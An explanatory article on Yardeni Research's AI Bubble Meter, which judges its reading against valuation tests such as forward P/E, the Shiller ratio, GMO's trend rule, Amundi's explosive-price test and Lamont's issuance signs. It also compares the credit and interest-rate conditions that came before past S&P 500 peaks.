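# Yardeni Research's AI Bubble Meter and how to judge its reading

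## What Yardeni Research released and what it found

The AI Bubble Meter gauges the danger in artificial-intelligence stocks. Yardeni Research, an American firm that sells economic and market analysis to investors, released it in October 2026. The firm built it with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies at the center of the boom. The meter addresses two questions that people have argued about since the boom began, whether investors have bid up AI companies beyond anything their profits could repay and, if so, whether a crash is near. The answers matter even to people who have never chosen to buy a technology share, because most American retirement savers own the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, in some form. Fortune (2026) reported that the ten biggest companies in the index made up roughly 40% of its value by the start of 2026. The index had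 not been so top-heavy since the 1960s.

Using the meter, Yardeni Research found that a bubble exists and that the changes in credit and interest rates that came before past bear markets had not fully emerged. It also found that only 9% of past periods resembling the present one led to a bear market within two years.

Much else about the release is not established, including the day in October, who built the meter, where it first appeared, which indicators feed it, how many past periods are behind the 9%, and how much of the work Claude did. These gaps are serious. For example, 9% from eleven cases deserves much less trust than 9% from several hundred, though the two would look the same in a headline.

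### Yardeni and AI stocks before the meter

Ed Yardeni is a veteran Wall Street economist, best known for coining the phrase "bond vigilantes" for investors who push up a government's borrowing costs by selling its bonds when they dislike its policies. His firm's main public outlet is Yardeni QuickTakes, a newsletter with more than 26,000 readers by its own count. Paying subscribers get five to eight posts a week and everyone else gets one to three. Some posts are free, some are free only for the first few paragraphs, and some are entirely for subscribers, including Yardeni's (2026) October 31 post about AI "spooking" investors, *US MARKET CALL*. This is normal for a firm that sells research, but it means that a conclusion can circulate widely while only customers see the analysis behind it.

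The firm had been changing its emphasis on AI for two years before the meter came out. In a 2024 note, it wrote that AI had the hallmarks of an inflating bubble. In 2025, it published a post called "A Bubble In Bubble Fears", a title that suggests the worry itself was excessive. Then, in December 2025, Yardeni said that it no longer made sense to recommend overweighting technology stocks, which means holding more of them than their share of the index. If technology were 35% of the index, a portfolio with 40% in technology would be overweight. Fortune linked this advice to the market's concentration in a few giant companies. An investor can accept the advice without believing in a bubble, because a portfolio concentrated in ten companies is risky even at fair prices.

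On August 25, 2026, Yardeni (2026) again reassured readers in *Peak Fear?*, saying that fear had peaked, bond yields might have, and earnings and AI had not. Part of the case was the contrarian view that stocks tend to do well when many people are worried, because the worriers have already sold. Yardeni cited the gloom of the investors Ray Dalio and Jeremy Grantham as a sign of widespread worry. *The AI-Led Pullback*, an undated Yardeni post, is similarly contrarian. It compares the AI crisis that many investors fear with the US recession that forecasters had awaited for most of four years and that never came.

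Less than three weeks after that reassurance, on September 12, the firm became more cautious. It gave its main scenario, a decade of strong growth that it calls the "Roaring 2020s", a 70% chance instead of the earlier 80%, which left 30% for a bearish outcome, up by ten points. On September 15, Yardeni (2026), in *Proceed With Caution*, pushed back the date at which he expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,400 from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2027, and set a new year-end target of 7,900. He still expected no recession before the end of the decade, but he had changed his estimate of how much investors would pay for a given amount of profit. On October 14, Yardeni (2026), in *Continue To Proceed With Caution*, repeated that he was concerned about valuations, not earnings. Looking back in November, Yardeni (2026), in *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?*, listed "concerns about the AI trade"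 among the reasons, along with geopolitical conflict, rising bond yields and domestic political uncertainty.

The meter's reading, a bubble without an imminent crash, is very close to what the firm already believed. The meter and Yardeni's own opinion should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence, though their agreement does not make the reading wrong. People who build a gauge choose its inputs, and those with a settled view of the market tend to find some inputs more sensible than others.

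The other is the gap between two figures. Within about a month, the firm published a 30% chance of a bearish outcome and a finding that 9% of similar periods ended in a bear market. Both can be reasonable. The 30% is a judgment, which Yardeni labeled subjective, and a bearish outcome could be milder than a bear market. The 9% is a count of past cases. Still, a reader who saw only the meter's figure would be less worried than the firm's own forecasters were in September.

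### The terms

A **bubble** is a state in which prices are so far above what plausible future profits justify that a large fall is likely, though nobody knows when. Suppose investors value an AI company at $1,000 billion, the company could plausibly be earning $30 billion a year ten years from now, and mature companies sell for 20 times their annual profit. In ten years it would be worth $600 billion. A buyer who wants a return of 8% a year should pay only about $280 billion for it today, ignoring dividends, so at $1,000 billion the shares are in a bubble. If the plausible profit were $110 billion a year instead, the same calculation would give about $1,020 billion, and the price would be fair. Most arguments over whether AI is a bubble are about how much profit is plausible.

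The technology writer Azeem Azhar distinguishes a boom from a bubble in nearly the same way. In Fortune (2025), Azhar described a bubble as a phase in which prices and investment rise fast and valuations move far from realistic earning power, whereas in a boom the fundamentals eventually catch up. Azhar acknowledged that the two look much alike while prices are still rising. Before Yardeni Research released its meter, Azhar had offered a live dashboard to tell them apart, with five gauges covering strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, valuations and the quality of funding.

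**Forward earnings** are the profits that analysts expect companies to make over the next twelve months. Dividing the price of a share or an index by them gives the forward price-earnings ratio, or forward P/E. For the end of 2026, the next twelve months are 2027, when Yardeni expected the companies in the S&P 500 to earn $425 per index share. His original forward P/E of 19.8 would put the index at about 8,415, and the 18.6 he later lowered it to would put it at about 7,905. These figures round to his targets of 8,400 and 7,900, so the whole cut came from the lower ratio. The measure's weakness is that it relies on a forecast of earnings. If profits came in at $340 instead of $425, an investor who had bought at 7,900 would have paid more than 23 times earnings while believing it was 18.6.

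A **bear market** is a fall of at least 20% in a broad share index from its last peak. If the S&P 500 peaks at 8,000, the bear market begins at 6,400. A drop to 6,500, nearly 19%, would not count. The cutoff matters for any statistic like the meter's 9%, because a few near misses in the historical record can change the result considerably. It is not established whether Yardeni Research used the 20% threshold, though that is the usual one, or whether it measured from closing prices.

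A **credit spread** is the extra yield that a borrower pays over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) gave the ten-year Treasury yield as 5.10% on October 15. A company that borrowed for ten years at 6.60% that day would have paid a spread of 1.5 percentage points, or an extra $15 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Lenders have little fear that the Treasury will default, so the spread is mostly what they charge for the risk that the company will not repay them.

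A **trigger** is a change in credit or interest rates that has come before past bear markets. If the spread in the last example doubled to 3 points, a company with $10 billion of debt to refinance would owe another $150 million a year. A rich company could easily absorb that, but one that depends on borrowing might cancel a data center. That would cut orders for the makers of chips and cooling equipment, lower the profits analysts expect from them, and push down share prices. Higher interest rates can also hurt share prices directly, by reducing what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 that is ten years away is worth about $61 today to an investor who wants 5% a year, and about $56 to one who wants 6%. That one-point rise cuts the value by 9%, even if nothing about the business changes. The effect is greatest for companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, which is true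 of many AI companies.

High prices are the fuel rather than a trigger in this sense, so the meter could show a bubble without a full set of warning signs. "Not fully emerged" is a vague phrase, though. It could mean that every trigger had partly emerged, or that some had emerged and others had not. Yardeni's posts from the second half of October fit the second reading better. Lenders were charging weaker AI borrowers more, which Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, expected to "deflate the AI bubble without bursting it", while Yardeni (2026), in *Is AI Useless?*, found no such rise for the strongest technology companies.

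### A bubble that has not burst

The meter's findings are better read as two separate claims. The first, that there is a bubble, is about what AI companies will earn and what investors pay for those earnings today. To support it, an analyst needs profit forecasts and a defensible way to turn them into a price. The second, that the bubble has not burst, is about what share prices have done so far, and a chart of the index mostly settles it. People tend to infer from the second claim that the bubble will not burst soon, but neither claim supports that forecast, which needs its own evidence about triggers and how long past bubbles lasted.

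Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, published a commentary in August that distinguishes between these. It presents three valuation measures that all point to a bubble in US shares, but cautions that bubbles often grow larger and last longer than people expect. The best-known example is from the 1990s. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly raised the question of "irrational exuberance" in asset prices. The S&P 500 stood at about 744. It roughly doubled before peaking in March 2000, and at the bottom of the bear market that followed, in October 2002, it was at about 777, still slightly higher than when he spoke. Greenspan may have seen the bubble early, or there may have been no bubble in 1996 and one formed later. The crash is consistent with both explanations, so only evidence about whether 1996 prices were justified could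 settle the question.

This confusion can also cost investors money. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, warned investors against leaving the market even if they believe it is in a bubble, because the last stretch of a rally is typically the steepest. He suggested hedging instead with cheaper holdings such as UK stocks and energy companies. Investors who sell as soon as they identify a bubble miss those late gains, but staying fully invested because it has not burst risks losses once the rally ends.

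A bear market can also happen without a bubble, as in early 2020, when the pandemic caused the S&P 500 to fall by about a third. And an AI bubble could burst without causing a bear market in the broad index. Suppose the ten biggest companies, which make up 40% of the S&P 500, were all AI stocks. If they lost 40% of their value and every other share held steady, the index would fall 16%, less than the 20% that marks a bear market. The ten would have to fall by half to bring the index down 20% by themselves. In practice other shares would probably fall too, making the index's loss larger, but the example shows that the 9% applies to the whole market and not to AI companies specifically.

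A bubble can even end without a fall in prices. If a share trades at 40 times earnings and its price stays flat for five years while profits grow 12% a year, it ends up at about 23 times earnings. The excess valuation is gone, but investors have lost five years of returns and, after inflation, some of their money.

The meter's combined reading is therefore hard to prove wrong. Yardeni Research can point to its finding of a bubble if the market crashes in 2027, or to its estimate that only 9% of outcomes are bad if nothing happens before the end of 2028. A crash would not refute the 9% either, since events with those odds happen about one time in eleven. The finding of a bubble has to be judged by the profits that AI companies go on to earn, and the 9% by how the firm chose and counted its past cases.

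## Testing whether AI stocks are in a bubble

Nobody knows how much profit AI companies will make in the 2030s, so analysts test for a bubble by comparing share prices with next year's expected profits, the past decade's actual profits, and the long-run trend of prices. They also look at what the buyers and sellers of shares are doing. Nearly all of these tests gave similar results in 2000, but their results conflicted in late 2026. Most of the disagreement depends on whether the recent jump in profits will last.

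### Price and next year's profits

The S&P 500's forward P/E, its price divided by forecast earnings, was 17.7 on November 5, 2026, according to a post by the market commentator Charlie Bilello that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). It was 24.4 on March 23, 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, according to a release on Publicnow from FactSet, which collects analysts' forecasts. By this measure, shares were not expensive in late 2026. The ratio was below its five-year (19.8) and ten-year (19.1) averages and about equal to its 15-year average (17.6).

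The S&P 500's forward P/E had fallen since January, when Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, put it at 22.2, because profit forecasts rose much faster than share prices. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports Yardeni Research's own figures. Between the start of the year and October 21, forward earnings rose 31% and the index rose 13.3%. Dividing 1.133 by 1.31 gives 0.865, a fall of 13.5% in the ratio. So the firm found a bubble in the same month that its own figures showed the index getting cheaper relative to expected profits. These findings are consistent only if the bubble finding rests on something other than the index's forward P/E.

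Even the November figure was soon out of date. Yardeni (2026), in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*, reported that the S&P 500 rose 5.6% in the last full week of November. If forecasts are unchanged, that rise adds about one point to the ratio, though part of it recovered losses from a selloff earlier in the month.

The ratio's main weakness is its reliance on forecasts. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) cites FactSet data showing that, over the past 25 years, analysts' estimates at the start of the year were on average 5.9% too high, and were too high in 16 of the 25 years. An error of 5.9% would raise a ratio of 17.7 only to about 18.7. For the ratio to reach the 24.4 of March 2000, profits would have to be about 27% below forecast. That is far outside the usual error, but the usual error is a poor guide to what happens when an investment boom ends. The forecast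 for 2027 was also demanding, since analysts expected the companies in the index to earn a record $427.70 per share, nearly 17% more than in 2026.

### Price and the past decade's profits

The economist Robert Shiller popularized a ratio that uses no forecasts. It divides the inflation-adjusted price of the index by its average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, so one boom or recession doesn't distort it much. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) put it at 40.3 on data from September 2026, the highest since its peak of 44.2 in late 1999. In his half of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, puts the peak at 43.5 in early 2000 and the average since 1880 at 17.6. By this measure, American shares were more than twice as expensive as their historical average and within 10% of the record.

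The same market can look ordinary on one ratio and extreme on the other because profits have grown so fast. Suppose a company earned $5 a share, after inflation, in each of nine years and $10 in the tenth, and its shares cost $200. Its ten-year average profit is $5.50, which gives a Shiller ratio of 36, while the price is 20 times the latest profit. The Shiller ratio overstates how expensive the shares are if the company can keep earning $10, while the lower ratio understates it if profit drops back to $5.

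The Shiller ratio's main weakness is that it treats a lasting improvement in profits as mostly temporary for years. It is also a poor guide to the near future. Leger found that valuations have limited power to predict returns over one to five years, but his model based on the ratio predicts that the S&P 500 will return only 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years.

Neither ratio accounts for interest rates. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, corrects for this by inverting each ratio to get profits as a percentage of price, then subtracting the inflation-adjusted yield on a ten-year Treasury bond. The result is roughly the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds. In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont found that it was between 1.6% and 2.6% in November 2025, depending on the version. It was zero or negative during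 the dot-com bubble.

Real long-term interest rates then rose by about one percentage point in 2026, by Lamont's estimate. The forward P/E fell from 22.2 to 17.7, which raised expected profits from 4.5% of price to 5.6%, enough to cancel the rise in rates. The Shiller ratio was about 40 in both January and September, so by that measure shares lost about one percentage point of their advantage over bonds. Adjusting for interest rates therefore does not settle the disagreement between the two ratios.

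### Concentration and the "air" in technology stocks

Concentration is the market value of a chosen group of companies divided by the value of the whole index. One version is the share of the ten biggest companies, which is about 40%. *AI Boom or Bubble?* (Defend, Lepetit and Roncalli, 2026), a working paper from the French asset manager Amundi, calculates another version for AI stocks alone. They made up 31.4% of the S&P 500 on March 31, 2026, compared with 44.8% for technology, media and telecom stocks in February 2000. But the 2000 group had 96 companies and the AI group has only 48, so today's market depends on fewer businesses.

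These figures depend on which companies count as AI companies. Amundi's team includes a stock if its price moves closely enough with a basket of core AI stocks, after they remove the movement of the overall market. In September 2025 that method gave 44 stocks worth 38.2% of the index, while J.P. Morgan, according to Chancellor, counted 30 AI-linked stocks worth 44%. By the end of December Amundi's figure had dropped to 27.7%, although its group had one more stock and AI shares had gained 25.5% over the year. Most likely, the shares of one or more very large companies no longer moved closely enough with the basket to qualify.

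A more basic problem is that companies' large share of the index's value doesn't show that they are overpriced. Companies that earn 40% of all profits should make up roughly 40% of the value. Yardeni therefore compared the two shares. Yardeni QuickTakes' *A Bubble In Bubble Fears?* (October 2025) reported that the technology and communication services sectors made up 44.9% of the S&P 500's value and 37.4% of its forward earnings. In the bubble of 1999–2000, those shares peaked at 40.7% and 23.8%.

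Dividing the two sectors' share of the index's value by their share of its earnings gives their forward P/E as a multiple of the index's, which was 1.20 in 2025 and 1.71 in the earlier bubble. In October 2025 the index traded at 22.7 times forward earnings, so the two sectors traded at about 27 times and everything else at about 20. The same calculation with the index's March 2000 ratio of 24.4 gives about 42 for technology and 19 for everything else. Investors in 2000 were paying 71% more for a dollar of expected technology profit than for a dollar of expected profit in the index as a whole, compared with 20% more in 2025. This is why Yardeni thought the later bubble had "less air".

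The comparison is rough. Yardeni gave the peak of each share, and the two peaks may have come in different months. If they did, technology's share of earnings was below 23.8% when its share of value peaked, and the true ratio was higher than 1.71, which would strengthen his case. But the two sectors leave out Amazon and Tesla, which the index's compilers group with retailers and carmakers. The figures were also a year old when the meter came out. Much of the optimism about profits since then has been about chipmakers, so technology's share of expected earnings has probably grown.

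The more serious reply is that AI spending inflates the earnings themselves. Chancellor quotes the strategist Gerard Minack on the accounting. A company that sells equipment books its whole profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over years. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that cost the chipmaker $20 billion to produce. That year, the chipmaker reports a $40 billion profit. The cloud company spreads the cost over six years, so it reports an expense of only $10 billion. The index's total profit rises by $30 billion before the chips have earned anything. If the cloud company then stops buying, the chipmaker's $40 billion profit disappears, but the $10 billion annual expense continues for another five years.

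A longer schedule for the buyer makes the early boost bigger. Chancellor notes that Google and Microsoft each lengthened their schedules from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta went from three to five and a half. On a three-year schedule, the expense in the example would be $20 billion a year, and the first-year boost would shrink to $20 billion.

If expected profits in the two sectors were 25% too high in October 2025, correcting them would raise the ratio from 1.20 to about 1.39. They would have to be about 68% too high for the ratio to reach the 2000 figure of 1.71. Yardeni's comparison therefore still shows less sign of a bubble in 2025 than in 2000, unless a very large part of expected technology profit was a by-product of the building boom. That is easy to imagine for Nvidia, most of whose sales are to data centers, but not for Microsoft's office software.

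The worry has some historical support. GMO (2026), an asset manager that Jeremy Grantham co-founded, found that since 1985 market returns have tended to be weaker after non-financial companies in the S&P 500 invested heavily. Four decades contain only a few investment booms, so this evidence is suggestive at best. In the October analysis that reported the 31% rise in forward earnings, Yardeni Research also questioned how long chipmakers could count on such strong demand and pricing power.

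### GMO's two-standard-deviation rule

GMO has a test for bubbles that doesn't use profits. It compares an asset's price, after inflation, with the long-term trend of that price. The asset counts as a bubble if its price is more than two standard deviations above the trend. The standard deviation measures how far the price typically strays from the trend. Suppose the trend puts a share index at 4,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000 points. The index would count as a bubble above 6,000. If deviations from the trend followed a bell curve, the index would be that high only about 2% of the time.

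GMO identified more than 300 such episodes across all the asset types for which it had good historical data. Grantham reports that a few were not bubbles, because the world had really changed. Examples are oil after 1970 and India's stock market as the country's economy became more capitalist. But in the stock markets of large developed countries, every bubble broke and prices fell all the way back to the trend. His American examples are 1929, 1972 and 2000.

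The current case is the only one that has not followed the pattern. American shares peaked in December 2021, and the S&P 500 lost about 25% in the bear market of 2022. Under GMO's rule, prices should have kept falling to their trend. Grantham thinks that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of that year cut the fall short by setting off a new boom. In January 2026 he concluded that the US market had been in bubble territory for a long time and that the bubble would burst "sooner or later". But he did not see the usual signs of a top, such as a collapse in the most speculative stocks while the broad market holds up. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he called the economy's reliance on AI spending "terra incognita" but did not issue a warning like his July 2008 letter, which began "Abandon ship."

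Most of the three hundred cases are of little use here, because commodities, currencies and small stock markets behave differently from the S&P 500. Far fewer large developed stock markets have gone through a bubble, and several of those bubbles happened at the same time in countries whose markets move together, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A trend that an analyst fits today also includes prices from after each crash, which pull the trend down and make the earlier peak look more extreme than it could have looked at the time. It is not established how far GMO's study avoids this look-ahead bias.

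The rule also cannot detect a lasting change until long after it has happened. If AI permanently raises the growth of corporate profits, the price of American shares should move above its old trend and stay there, as oil did. Grantham answers that investors have made this argument about every great innovation since the railways, and that railways, radio and the internet changed the world but still ruined many people who bought at the top. That history is a strong reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish what AI companies will earn, and Grantham's "sooner or later" sets no date by which he could turn out to be wrong.

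### Amundi's test for explosive prices

Amundi's team ran a test that is nearly the opposite of GMO's. Where GMO measures how high the price is, they measured whether valuations were feeding on themselves. In a bubble, people buy because prices have been rising, and their buying makes prices rise faster. Statisticians look for this with a simple equation:

P/E now = constant + ρ × P/E one period earlier + random shock

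The coefficient ρ (rho) determines what happens to a disturbance. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades. If ρ is exactly 1, the disturbance persists, and the ratio wanders without tending to return to any level. If ρ is above 1, the disturbance grows each period, and the series is explosive. At a value of 1.078, a disturbance would double in about nine periods. Because an estimate can come out slightly above 1 by chance, the team also calculated a test statistic, which had to exceed 2.438 for them to be 99% confident that the process was explosive.

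Defend and colleagues applied this to technology, media and telecom stocks in 1997–1999 and to AI stocks in 2023–2025. These are their results for the forward P/E:

| | Technology, media and telecom, 1997–1999 | AI stocks, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the first year | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Average in the second year | 24.6 | 27.9 |
| Average in the third year | 34.5 | 27.4 |
| Highest value | 43.5 | 36.9 |
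| Estimate of ρ | 1.078 | 0.995 |
| Test statistic (explosive above 2.438) | 2.658 | −0.365 |

The dot-com group's valuation almost doubled in two years, and the test flagged it as explosive. AI stocks returned 267% from 2023 through 2025, compared with 55% for the rest of the index, but their valuation drifted down because profits grew even faster. Their annual gains shrank from 88% in 2023 to 56% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, while the dot-com group made its biggest gains in the last two years of its run. The team concluded that the AI boom did not qualify as a speculative bubble through 2025, but warned about concentration and said that 2026 would be the real test.

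This is good evidence against a bubble in which investors pay ever more for each dollar of profit, but much weaker evidence against a bubble in the profits themselves. The team tested P/E ratios, not prices, so if data-center spending has temporarily raised AI companies' earnings, it has also lowered those ratios. Grantham makes the related point that investors tend to put a high multiple on peak profits, citing 1929 as an example.

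The test can also easily miss a bubble. A coefficient of 0.995 is hard to distinguish from 1 with only three years of data, so a negative result means only that the team did not detect explosive behavior. For the S&P 500 as a whole in 1997–1999, the same test gave a statistic of 1.039, well short of the threshold, but the index then lost about half its value.

### Lamont's four horsemen

Lamont looks at what people in the market are doing as well as at prices. He has four signs, which he calls the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse:

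- **Overvaluation:** prices are unreasonably high by historical norms and in the opinion of experts.
- **Bubble beliefs:** unusually many investors think that prices are too high but will go higher.
- **Issuance:** companies are selling unusually large amounts of stock, including through initial public offerings (IPOs), and buying back little.
- **Inflows:** unusually many newcomers are buying shares.

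All four signs were present in 2000. At the end of 2025, Lamont counted three. He considered overvaluation plausible but "not a slam-dunk case". Bubble beliefs were easy to find, with 67% of individual investors in one October 2025 survey calling the market overvalued. Inflows were also present, as foreigners had bought about 1% of all US shares in a year and American amateurs were trading heavily.

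Issuance was missing, and Lamont gives it more weight than beliefs or inflows because it is easier to measure and to compare across time. He considers it informative because executives know their own companies better than outsiders do. *Bubble Watch, Part 1* uses Nvidia as an example. Asking its chief executive whether the shares are overpriced would be useless, since executives nearly always say their stock is cheap, but a sale of new shares would hint that he thinks otherwise. It would be only a hint, because companies issue shares for many reasons. Lamont told Fortune (2026) that every big stock bubble since the South Sea Bubble of 1720 has come with a wave of new shares. In 2000, net issuance, meaning sales of stock minus buybacks, was more than 5% of the market's total value. In November 2025 it was −0.9%, meaning companies bought back more than they sold. Lamont therefore said in the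 January interview that there was no bubble, then corrected himself: "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet."

One objection at the time was that Lamont was looking at the wrong market, because AI companies were selling plenty of stock privately. Chancellor notes that AI start-ups raised more than $200 billion in 2025 without going public. Lamont allowed that there might be a bubble in private markets, but said he saw none in the public market.

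Then the private companies began to go public. In June, just before the huge IPO of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, Lamont wrote that "the season of chaos is at hand" (Fortune, 2026). By November he had changed his mind and put the chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026). His figures in Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* show net issuance of $2.4 trillion over the twelve months to November 12, or 3.1% of the market's value, which was still below the peaks of 2000 and 2021.

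SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of that number. Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value, even though an IPO usually sells only a small part of the company. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. The seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) issued a net $276 billion, so all the other companies together still bought back $84 billion more stock than they issued. The issuance came from a few very large companies, nearly all of them heavily involved in AI, whereas in 2000 the rush to sell shares was broad.

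Lamont admits that one company is not enough to make a wave of share sales, but he adds that in such a concentrated market the waves may be concentrated too. He is also unsure whether companies are selling because they think their shares are overpriced or because they need money for data centers, and he told Lichtenberg that it "could be both". Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion in stock to fund its AI spending. Issuance is a sign of a bubble only if companies are selling because they think their shares are overpriced.

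His baseline has also changed. In January he wrote that companies were buying back around $500 billion more stock a year than they sold. In his November figures, which draw on partly different data, net buybacks were only $69 billion in the year to November 2025. Companies have shifted toward issuing stock by either measure, but the size of the shift depends on the method.

Lamont said that a successful IPO by Anthropic would make him more certain, as would a wave of smaller ones, about five a week. Anthropic went public the day after Lichtenberg's article appeared, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day. Adding that value to Lamont's total would bring net issuance to about 5% of the market, close to the level of 2000, but two companies would account for nearly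 all of it. Lamont's 70% is a judgment, not the output of a formula, and whether a reader goes above or below it will depend on whether they think two giant listings amount to a mania.

Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School got a much higher number by using large language models to score financial articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their index put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) notes that 97% is the top of a range of estimates. The economists also found that the press gives many false alarms. Their index is closest to Lamont's second sign, bubble beliefs, which he had already marked as present when he decided that there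 was no bubble.

### Where the tests agree, and why they give no date

The tests agree more than their conclusions suggest. American shares are very expensive compared with the profits of the past decade but not with the profits analysts expect next year, and AI stocks through 2025 had not shown the runaway valuations of the late 1990s. These results are consistent with each other if profits have risen enormously and investors expect them to stay high. Grantham thinks they will not stay high, while Amundi's team took them more or less at face value. The tests therefore support a conditional finding that there is a bubble if a large part of today's AI profit depends on a pace of spending that cannot continue. Yardeni Research's finding that a bubble exists goes further, and it needs evidence about whether profits will last, which valuation ratios do not provide.

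Counting how many tests point to a bubble would also overstate the evidence. The Shiller ratio, GMO's rule and Lamont's first sign all rise when the S&P 500 rises, so they will often agree just because they share that input. Any gauge that combines several measures into one score has the same problem.

None of the tests can be used to predict when a bubble will end, because they measure how far prices are from an estimate of value, not what would make shareholders sell. American shares passed their 1929 peak on the Shiller ratio in mid-1997, according to Chancellor, and kept climbing for almost three more years. A ratio of about 40 could fall by a third, to about 27, over two years or over 16. Over two years, the fall would cost investors about 18% a year, which is a crash unless profits soar. Over 16 years, it would cost them about 2.5% a year, which ordinary profit growth could offset completely.

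Something else has to force the sale. *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* (Inker and Pease, 2026) raises the possibility that a growing supply of stock, rather than weaker demand for AI, will break the bubble, because investors have to find the money to buy the new shares. In the past, the pressure has more often come from lenders and interest rates.

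## Checking the credit and interest-rate triggers

More expensive credit usually ends a boom in stages. First, it lowers the present value of distant profits. When the interest rate rises from 4% to 5%, the present value of a $100 profit due in ten years falls from $67.56 to $61.39. The same rise reduces the value of a profit due next year by only 1%, and of one due in twenty years by 17%.

The reason rates rise also matters, because rising rates in a strengthening economy can leave share prices unharmed. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate forever, its fair price is next year's profit divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the shares are worth 25 times profit. If the discount rate rises to 9%, they are worth 20 times profit, a fall of a fifth. But if growth also rises to 5%, they are still worth 25 times profit.

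Next, weak borrowers lose their funding. Suppose a cloud company plans a $10 billion data center that would earn 11% of its cost each year, after running expenses and depreciation. If the company borrows the whole sum at 7%, it would make $400 million a year. At 12%, it would lose $100 million a year, so it cancels the project.

The cancellation can then reduce suppliers' sales. If $6 billion of that budget was for chips and no other customer bought them, the chipmaker might lose $4 billion of profit. If investors had valued the chipmaker at 20 times earnings and expected a similar order every year, its market value would fall by $80 billion. Another customer would probably take the chips after a single cancellation, but a dozen cancellations at once could cause this kind of loss. Lower share prices also make it harder for other companies in the industry to raise money by selling stock, which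 can lead to more cancellations.

Something like this happened after the dot-com peak. Telecom companies that had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable ran short of money and stopped ordering equipment. Cisco, which made much of that equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. The following year it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

### The year before earlier market peaks

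The table shows what happened to interest rates and credit in the twelve months before six S&P 500 peaks. The credit spread here is the yield on corporate bonds rated Baa, Moody's lowest investment grade, minus the ten-year Treasury yield. Yields and spreads are monthly averages.

| Peak | Federal Reserve's policy rate | Ten-year Treasury yield | Baa spread (percentage points) | Later fall in the S&P 500 |
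|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | Up from about 3.5% to 5.9% | 6.0% to 6.5% | 2.3 to 1.4 | 48% |
| March 2000 | Up from 4.75% to 6% | 5.2% to 6.3% | 2.3 to 2.1 | 49% |
| October 2007 | Steady at 5.25%, then down to 4.75% in September | 4.7% to 4.5% | 1.7 to 2.0 | 57% |
| January 2022 | Near zero, with increases expected soon | 1.1% to 1.8% | 2.2 to 1.8 | 25% |
| August 1987 | Up from about 6.2% to 6.7% | 7.2% to 8.8% | 3.0 to 2.0 | 34% |
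| February 2020 | Down from 2.25–2.5% to 1.5–1.75% | 2.7% to 1.5% | 2.3 to 2.1 | 34% |

Interest rates fit the idea of a trigger fairly well. Treasury yields rose before four of the six peaks. The 2007 peak fits partially, because the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had raised its rate from 1% to 5.25% between 2004 and 2006, too early to fall within a twelve-month window.

A broad credit spread has mostly been a late signal for an investor trying to get out in time. The Baa spread widened before only one of the six peaks, in 2007, and then by about a quarter of a point. It narrowed before the other five, which means lenders were becoming more relaxed as the market approached its top. The big increases came later. The spread reached about 6 points in December 2008, more than a year after share prices had peaked.

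Weaker borrowers gave an earlier warning in 2007. Bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) were already falling in February, eight months before the stock market peaked. In March, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the effect on the wider economy seemed "likely to be contained".

The 1987 crash fits the pattern only in part. Yields rose by 1.6 points before the peak, and the S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value on a single day that October. But only the first stage of the mechanism happened, since borrowers kept their funding and the economy kept growing. The index was back at its old high within two years. The 2020 crash doesn't fit the pattern, because a virus caused it. The Fed had been cutting rates and spreads were calm, so a gauge that tracks only credit and interest rates would have missed it.

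The table also leaves out false alarms because it lists only times when the market fell. Between February 1994 and February 1995, the Fed doubled its rate from 3% to 6% and the ten-year yield climbed to about 8%, but the S&P 500 never fell much more than 9%. In early 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the spread on junk bonds (those rated below investment grade) passed 8 percentage points, but no bear market followed. A researcher has to count false alarms as well as hits to estimate how much a trigger raises the odds of a bear market.

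### A study of credit booms

Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen (2022) made such a count for financial crises in *Predictable Financial Crises*. Using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, they looked for years in which borrowing and asset prices had both grown unusually fast over the previous three years. For businesses, this meant that growth in debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of all observations and growth in share prices was in the top third. For households, they applied the same cutoffs to household debt and house prices.

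The probability of a crisis within three years was about 45% after a business boom of this kind and about 37% after a household boom, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices had grown unusually fast. Fast growth in debt or prices alone raised the risk much less than fast growth in both. The crises often came two or three years after the warning.

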